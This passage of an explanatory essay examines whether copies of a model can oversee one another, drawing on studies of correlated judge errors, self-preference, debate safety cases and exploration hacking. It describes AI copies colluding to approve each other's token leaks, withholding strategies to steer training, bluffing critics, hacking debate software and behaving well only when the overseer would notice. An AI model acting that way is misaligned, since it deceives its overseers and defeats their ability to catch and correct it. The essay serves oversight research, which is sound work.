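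A copy that shares an unintended goal won't necessarily hide it. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 may truthfully describe that trigger when asked, since the question doesn't contain the factors. The recursion problem is most serious if the model pursues its goal all the time and can foresee that an honest review would hinder it.

Copies of M could approve a leak that M wrote for at least three reasons, and the person reading the verdict can't tell them apart:

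| Why a copy approves the leak | Would it approve the same leak in another model's code? | What a second copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot: it doesn't know that the headers contain tokens | Yes | The same gap in knowledge |
| Self-preference: it overrates code that resembles its own | Less often | The same leniency |
| Common goal: it recognises the leak, and the leak serves its goal | Yes, if that leak serves the goal too | The same reason to keep quiet |

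Developers could use the middle column as a test by planting the leak in code from several models, which would distinguish self-preference from a blind spot. To detect a shared goal, they would first have to guess what it is, because they would need to compare leaks that serve the goal with leaks that don't.

### Errors that judges have in common

Two judges can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Any measure of how alike they are should count only the agreement beyond that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on this formula:

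similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical models score 1. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows what similar errors do to a panel. All nine model judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. With independent errors, there would have been fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges whose votes would carry as much information as those of k correlated ones:

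k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As k grows, the result approaches 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.391, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Copies of one model probably do worse than a mixed panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The average between different models was 0.24. Copies of M share even the seed, although random sampling gives them some variety.

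A shared blind spot therefore produces confident wrong verdicts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a unanimous vote by ten judges contained only about 3.5 judges' worth of evidence. The errors can also follow a pattern that a model could learn. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were wrong, 51% of the mistakes were "contradiction" labels, although that label was right for only 16.5% of items. Training a model against such a panel would tend to push it towards whatever all the judges get wrong.

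### Leniency towards similar outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that leading language models recognise and favour their own outputs. Models that recognised their outputs more reliably also favoured them more, and further training could strengthen both tendencies.

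A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. Goel and colleagues got one by using questions with known answers. Nine judges, working without an answer key, decided whether 39 models' written answers to as many as 8,707 exam questions were right. The models also took a multiple-choice version of the test, which measured how much they knew.

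One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be weaker for the larger judges.

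But not every model favours its own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of questions, the self-ratings ranged from 38% lower than the other judges' ratings to 90% higher. A copy of M might therefore be unusually harsh on M's work, and developers can test whether it is too harsh or too lenient.

Hiding who wrote an output may not help, because a judge can still respond to its style. According to *UDA*, large models favour their own answers when the answers are anonymous, and showing the real names reduces this bias in large models but increases it in smaller ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that labels identifying an output's source can bias a verdict in either direction. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looks for the causes in response style and post-training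 data, which copies of a model share.

Leniency matters most for borderline outputs. Suppose each copy scores outputs from 0 to 10, the pass mark is 6, and self-preference adds one point to anything M wrote. A change that deserves 5.5 gets 6.5 on average. Averaging the scores of a hundred copies reduces the random variation, so the result is almost certain to be close to 6.5.

These experiments measured the quality of ordinary answers, so they provide little evidence about how a judge treats misconduct. A copy that overrates its own exam answers might still object if it noticed stolen credentials.

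### Protecting a common goal

Developers can measure a blind spot or a lenient tendency by testing the judge on enough outputs they understand. A judge that protects a goal could pass all of those tests, because it would be wrong only about the few outputs that matter to the goal. Comparing the verdicts of a hundred copies would not reveal the problem either, since they would all approve a change that protects the goal, just as they would all approve a harmless one.

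Whether a shared goal leads copies to protect each other depends on the goal. If a copy's goal is to earn reward for itself, it gains by exposing another copy whenever developers reward exposure. If its goal is for the tokens to be stolen, it doesn't matter which copy steals them, and reporting the theft would defeat the goal.

Copies of a model could act together without exchanging messages. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ways its own argument could fail. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, covers an AI research agent working in an isolated data centre. Developers reset the agent after each task so that it can't build up a plan over many tasks, but separate runs might still coordinate because they are the same underlying system and each can expect the others to choose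 as it does. The sketch also uses a model to simulate the human judge, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this model might misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

There is very little evidence about how likely this is. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) found that training on one caught case largely corrected monitors that the researchers had trained to cover for copies of themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that copies of an OpenAI model had joined in an unauthorised attack, but the copies were not judging one another's work. Neither result shows that ordinary training both gives a model an unintended goal and leads its copies to approve bad outputs to further that goal. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because a successful cover-up looks like any other approval.

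### An earlier version as judge

Hubinger points out that the recursion only has to work for the models that training passes through, not for every possible model. Developers could therefore build the overseer from an old version of M that they are confident in, and make sure that M never changes enough between inspections to deceive the overseer.

Suppose an overseer built from the trusted version starts to fail once M has trained for r more steps. Just before that point, the overseer checks the versions saved since the trusted one for the first that behaves unacceptably. Developers then retrain from the version before it in a way that avoids that behaviour.

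Searching 1,000 saved versions takes about ten examinations. If the last version is bad, the overseer examines number 500. If that one is acceptable, the fault appeared later and the overseer tries number 750; if not, it tries number 250, and it keeps halving the range in this way. If each examination has a 5% chance of a mistake, there is a 40% chance of at least one mistake in ten. Wrongly rejecting a version moves the search too early, so developers repeat some training unnecessarily. A wrong acceptance moves it too late, and they then retrain from a version that already has the fault. They could reduce that risk by restarting well before the version the search identifies. The method also assumes that a fault stays once it has appeared, and that the overseer can tell that the last version is bad.

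The trusted version has less knowledge than M, and it becomes more likely to accept a bad output from M as the capability gap grows. Developers can narrow the gap by making a newer version the judge, but only after the old judge has approved it. If the old judge approved a faulty version by mistake, the new judge would have that fault.

A weaker supervisor can still be useful to a stronger model. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters that had already learned the task. Across 15 language tasks, the stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, which was higher than their supervisors' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes. An earlier version of M may therefore be a less useful supervisor, since it probably makes many of the same mistakes as M. The stronger models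 in this experiment also had nothing to gain by exploiting their supervisors' errors, whereas a model trained on a judge's approval can gain by exploiting the judge's errors.

A reader put another difficulty to Hubinger. If M suddenly realises that its goals differ from its developers' and decides to hide this, the previous version may come to the same realisation and make the same decision when it examines M. Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem. He thought the previous version was already flawed, because it was going to become deceptive once it had thought about its situation. An overseer would have to detect this in advance, which he thought could be quite difficult. He again suggested checking for myopia.

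### Assistants from other developers

A model from another company has different weights, so it would share M's unintended goal only by coincidence or because similar training had produced the same goal. It is also less likely to favour M's style, but it may still have M's blind spots.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which developers would also use as assistants. The study is from early 2025 and covers only multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show how alike today's strongest models are when they judge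 code or conduct.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove shared errors. On one dataset, model family made a clear difference, but ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent ones. Using different models helps somewhat. If the error correlation falls from about 0.375 to 0.24, the most that any number of judges can be worth rises from 2.7 independent judges to 4.2.

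Two models can make the same mistakes, however, without sharing goals. Both might miss that request headers carry tokens, for example, though neither has any use for the tokens. Correlated errors are therefore a strong objection to relying on outside assistants to find what M overlooks, but a weaker objection to using them to report what M would conceal. Goel and colleagues mention that similar models might scheme together more easily, but they didn't test this.

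How developers combine the verdicts also matters. If eight copies of M and two outside models decide by majority, the copies always outvote the outside models. If any judge can block an output, one outside model that recognises the leak is enough to stop it. But giving more judges a veto leads to more wrong rejections, and an outside model lacks a copy's main advantage, which is knowing what M knows.

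### Paying each copy to expose the other

Debate still uses copies of the model but rewards them differently. If one copy, Alice, hides a leak and the other, Bob, reveals it, Bob wins. Bob might stay silent because they share a goal, but he would then lose the debate, and training should strengthen whatever wins debates.

Bob's incentive to expose Alice is weaker than it looks if one model plays both roles. In a typical set-up, Alice receives r and Bob receives 1 − r, so the model earns 1 in total whether Bob exposes Alice or covers for her. Training can still favour exposure, because it compares Bob's attempts with one another and reinforces the better ones, but only if some of those attempts expose Alice.

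Suppose Bob exposes Alice in one debate in a thousand. In a million debates, he will do so about a thousand times, which gives training plenty of examples to reinforce. If he does so in one debate in a billion, there is only a 0.1% chance that it will happen even once in a million debates. Rewards and verdicts would then stabilise, and developers might conclude that both players had learned to play well.

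This failure is a form of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One of Buhl and colleagues' examples is a debater that never uses a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. Their safety case rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
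- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

Exploration hacking would undermine the claim that training has taught the agent to play well. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. They say nobody knows how to get robust guarantees, and call this a "major gap" in their sketch. They are still optimistic, because whether a model has passed up reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming.

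One early idea is that developers could take many samples from a trusted model and check whether its best answers score higher than those of the model in training. If they do, the model in training is probably missing a strategy it could have found. But this test can reveal only strategies that the trusted model can find, so it has the same weakness as using an earlier version of M as the judge.

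Another idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Bob can't reduce her reward much, that is evidence that Alice had no serious weaknesses left. However, if Bob avoids certain attacks, more training of the same kind won't make him try them. Someone would have to start with a Bob who doesn't share the unintended goal, or find a way to force the attacks. Buhl and colleagues expect that exploration guarantees will need new methods for looking inside models.

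A guarantee would be useful only if the judge is mostly right, since a model that explores more thoroughly against a bad judge finds more ways to fool it. Even a successful argument would cover only settings where harm takes many bad actions. It would limit the share of wrong answers, so one catastrophic output that both copies protect could still fall within the limit. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each remaining error does as much damage as possible.

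Irving and colleagues described another way the incentive could fail. A strong enough Alice might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win from then on and neither loses by cooperating. Bob could stop this by pointing out what Alice is doing while the old rules still apply. They were uneasy about this because debate is safer if the players stay honest throughout training, but also if it can correct a player that suddenly stops being honest.

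### Players told to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the rewards in debate can overcome an instruction to mislead. They reused the set-up in which a critic had slowed reward hacking in mathematics, but told the solver to give wrong final answers. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Together, the two instructions amount to a cover-up, in which one copy of the model gives a wrong answer and the other vouches for it.

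At first, the solver followed the instruction. It jumped to answers that its working didn't support, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The critic missed obvious errors or accepted them. Training then restored the solver's accuracy to about the same peak as in runs without the instruction, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. With the ordinary judge, having a critic again made the verdicts more robust.

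The critic changed less. With the weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing throughout training, and the judge accepted its claims. Verdicts were worse than in debates without the misleading instructions, though the solver's accuracy improved just as much. The rewards can explain both results. A critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, so defending wrong answers lowers its reward. Attacking correct answers raises it as long as the judge can't tell that they are correct, so training did not discourage those attacks.

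Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test and leave misbehaviour that a model has learned in training to future work. The difference matters for the recursion problem because an instruction in a prompt competes with everything the model has learned, and the solver soon tried correct answers and was rewarded for them. A model with a learned goal might never try the behaviour that training needs to reward. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can end a cover-up when the players are willing to explore, but it leaves open whether copies with a common goal would be willing to.

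### Learning to look acceptable

All of these remedies aim to improve verdicts that developers would use in training. That brings back the objection that training on an overseer's verdicts teaches a model to look acceptable.

In one of Hubinger's own hard cases, a model under constant judgement may learn to predict what the overseer will call unacceptable. A well-behaved model can use this prediction to check its plans. A model with an unintended goal could use it to misbehave only when it expects the overseer to approve, and would pass the same inspections as the well-behaved model. Hubinger suggests giving the overseer access to the model's training history, which might show how the prediction developed and whether the model had shaped it to deceive.

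Hubinger replied that the verdicts only need to work before the model becomes deceptive, while the only danger is ordinary overfitting. He thinks developers have already lost if they wait until they have a finished model that may be deceptive. A reader disagreed, arguing that an overseer trained directly to detect deception could become good at detecting it even in a finished model, unless that model was much more intelligent than the overseer.

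Hubinger's reply assumes that the model starts out free of deception and that the overseer watches closely enough to catch any change. It also assumes that deception is preceded by a stage the overseer can recognise. The loss of myopia could be that stage, but in 2020 Hubinger acknowledged that nobody yet knew how easy myopia would be to verify. If a model could lose its myopia and become deceptive between two inspections, the warning would come too late.

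The reply also assumes that developers can control overfitting. Kenton's solver learned to fool its judge without being told to mislead it, so a judge can fail badly before any deception begins. A penalty based on that judge's verdicts would no longer steer the model away from deception. If the model did become deceptive, a copy of it working as the assistant would too, at the same time.
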